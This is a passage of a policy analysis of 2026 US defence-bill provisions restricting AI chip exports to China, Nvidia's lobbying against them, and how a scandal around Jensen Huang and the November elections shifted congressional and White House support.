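| Chip Security Act | Make Commerce require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad | Chipmakers | Leaders have agreed to put it in the defence bill |
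| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce require licences for renting chips over a network | Cloud providers | The House has passed it, but it is not one of the bills in the package |

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed the AI Overwatch Act, and the committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the original version would have required Commerce to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip licences, and Congress could have blocked a licence by enacting a joint resolution. Congress already reviews large arms sales in a similar way.

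The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress could have stopped a sale the president wanted only with two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Even the Democratic majorities that take office in January 2027 would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The notification requirement might have mattered more than the power to block sales. Mast released the figures on H200 licences in November 2026, six months after the last approvals they cover. With 30 days' notice, critics could have objected before the approvals.

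Sacks and other Trump allies attacked the bill in January for taking power away from the president. Newsmax reports that Mast called one such criticism "NVIDIA's lobbying talking points". But there is a serious argument for leaving the decision with the president, who can loosen a control in exchange for something, as Trump did with the Affiliates Rule in 2025. A ban written into law is of little use in negotiations because the other side knows the president can't easily remove it.

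Congress later turned the bill into something closer to a ban. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the latest version would ban for at least 18 months the sale to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) had described the ban in the November draft as permanent. If both descriptions are right, somebody obtained a significant concession, but it is unclear who. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so for now the ban would mostly prevent him from reversing that position. The H200 is one generation older, so the ban does not seem to cover it.

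The Chip Security Act, sponsored in the House by Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster, deals with smuggling. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection became harder to defend on November 30, 2026, when Nvidia told cloud companies abroad to use its own location software. According to Eastland, the bill would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Commerce would have to decide what counts, and it could satisfy the law with a weak standard that requires little more than Nvidia already does.

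The Remote Access Security Act would give the executive more power. BIS has already restricted remote access through its November rule, but lawyers doubt that existing law supports the whole rule. Similar provisions in the AI Overwatch Act might settle the question. Mast said in November that the White House had added language on foreign data centres to that bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Nvidia had been one of the strongest opponents of such limits.

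### The case against the bills

In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for the 1998 satellite controls warns against repeating them. He fears that tracking requirements and extra licences will drive customers to Chinese AI chips, much as the 1998 law drove satellite buyers to models without American parts. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

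The warning is strongest for countries outside China, where buyers who dislike being tracked by an American company may be able to buy elsewhere. It is weaker for China itself, because Huawei grew before any of these bills became law and Beijing was holding up imports of chips that Washington had approved. Satellite buyers could turn to experienced European manufacturers, but Huawei still can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, and the MATCH Act is meant to keep it from doing so.

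### What changed in November 2026

The bills were already advancing before the scandal over Huang. In July 2026 the Senate was putting all three into its defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House had passed a version without comparable provisions, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep them, as they had in 2025. In September Nvidia and AMD asked the White House and senior Commerce officials to get the chip provisions removed or softened, according to a Politico report summarised by Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. This kind of lobbying had worked the year before.

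On October 29 The New York Times reported the intelligence suspicions about Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, and her closeness to Jensen Huang. On November 3 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. On November 8 Jensen Huang admitted the affair to Nvidia's employees, and he resigned four days later.

Republican leaders moved quickly, with House Speaker Mike Johnson backing chip limits in the defence bill and Senate leader John Thune calling new limits highly probable, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The Democratic leaders, Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, also wanted new limits. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s truce* reports that by December 5 the White House had signalled that it would support some of the measures.

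| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What supporters wanted in the defence bill | GAIN AI Act | AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts |
| Nvidia's lobbying, July to September | $1.9 million | $2.15 million |
| White House | Lobbied against the bill | Added text to one bill and signalled support for some measures |
| Result in early December | Negotiators left it out | Leaders agreed to include all three |

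Nvidia lobbied at least as heavily in 2026 as in 2025, so a drop in lobbying can't explain why it lost. The White House's position changed between the two years, which fits both results. This supports the view that Nvidia's 2025 victory depended on the White House, although two cases with different bills can't prove it.

Nvidia also changed its public position. On November 30 it signalled that it was open to government limits on exports of its most advanced chips to American adversaries, according to The Standard. This conceded little, because the company was already barred from selling Blackwell chips to China and had told investors to expect no revenue from there. Continuing to resist had also become riskier, because a Democratic Congress could pass stricter bills in 2027. At the Senate hearing on December 3, Huang said that the highest-end chips should go to American companies first. Banks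 reminded him that he had called the GAIN AI Act detrimental, and Huang said he did not recall the comment or know the details of the bill.

### Whether the scandal decided it

Emily Kilcrease, a former American trade official, attributes the push for tougher chip export curbs to a combination of the scandal, the election and the approaching deadline for the defence bill, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*. The election gave Republicans a reason to settle the terms before Democrats took over. It also weakened Trump, which made it less risky for Republicans to oppose him.

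The defence bill helps explain why Trump might accept the measures. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants the military spending. But a must-pass bill protects a measure only after negotiators have included it, and in 2025, when Trump also needed a defence bill, the White House won during the negotiations.

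The scandal seems to have mattered mainly because it made access to Trump less useful to Nvidia. Officials told Mint that the president abruptly approved the H200 sales after Huang called him, upsetting months of planning for tighter controls. Such influence works best when few people are paying attention and no other politician has to defend the result. By November 2026, any Republican who helped remove the chip bills would have had to explain why he was doing Nvidia a favour.

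Public attention did not defeat Nvidia everywhere. At the height of the scandal, Trump pressed its board to take Huang back, and the board did. That took him only a few phone calls, but to remove the bills he would have needed help from congressional leaders who no longer wanted to give it. Public attention also needs a prepared bill to produce a law. The 2024 Senate hearing about Western chips in Russian missiles embarrassed four chipmakers but led to no comparable law. In November 2026 the chip bills were already written, had sponsors in both parties and were in the Senate's defence bill. Otherwise, the scandal might have produced only hearings.

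Most of the bills also had little to do with the scandal, because they were written for other purposes. The Chip Security Act directly addresses the suspicion that Megaspeed diverted chips. But a ban on selling Blackwells to China would not have stopped Megaspeed, a Singapore company, from buying them, and the MATCH Act concerns machines that Nvidia does not make. Public anger improved the bills' chances of passing, but it is little evidence that they would work.

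Neither chamber had voted on the final defence bill by December 5, and its text was not yet public. If the bills become law, the Commerce Department will still have to write the tracking standard and decide how to apply the new limits. The details of the standard will get far less press coverage than Huang's testimony did. Nvidia has been preparing for more work in Washington. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Washington Influence With New PAC As AI Regulations Loom* reports that the company set up a political action committee in August, through which employees can fund candidates, and that it hired Bruce Andrews, a former Commerce official, to run its external affairs.
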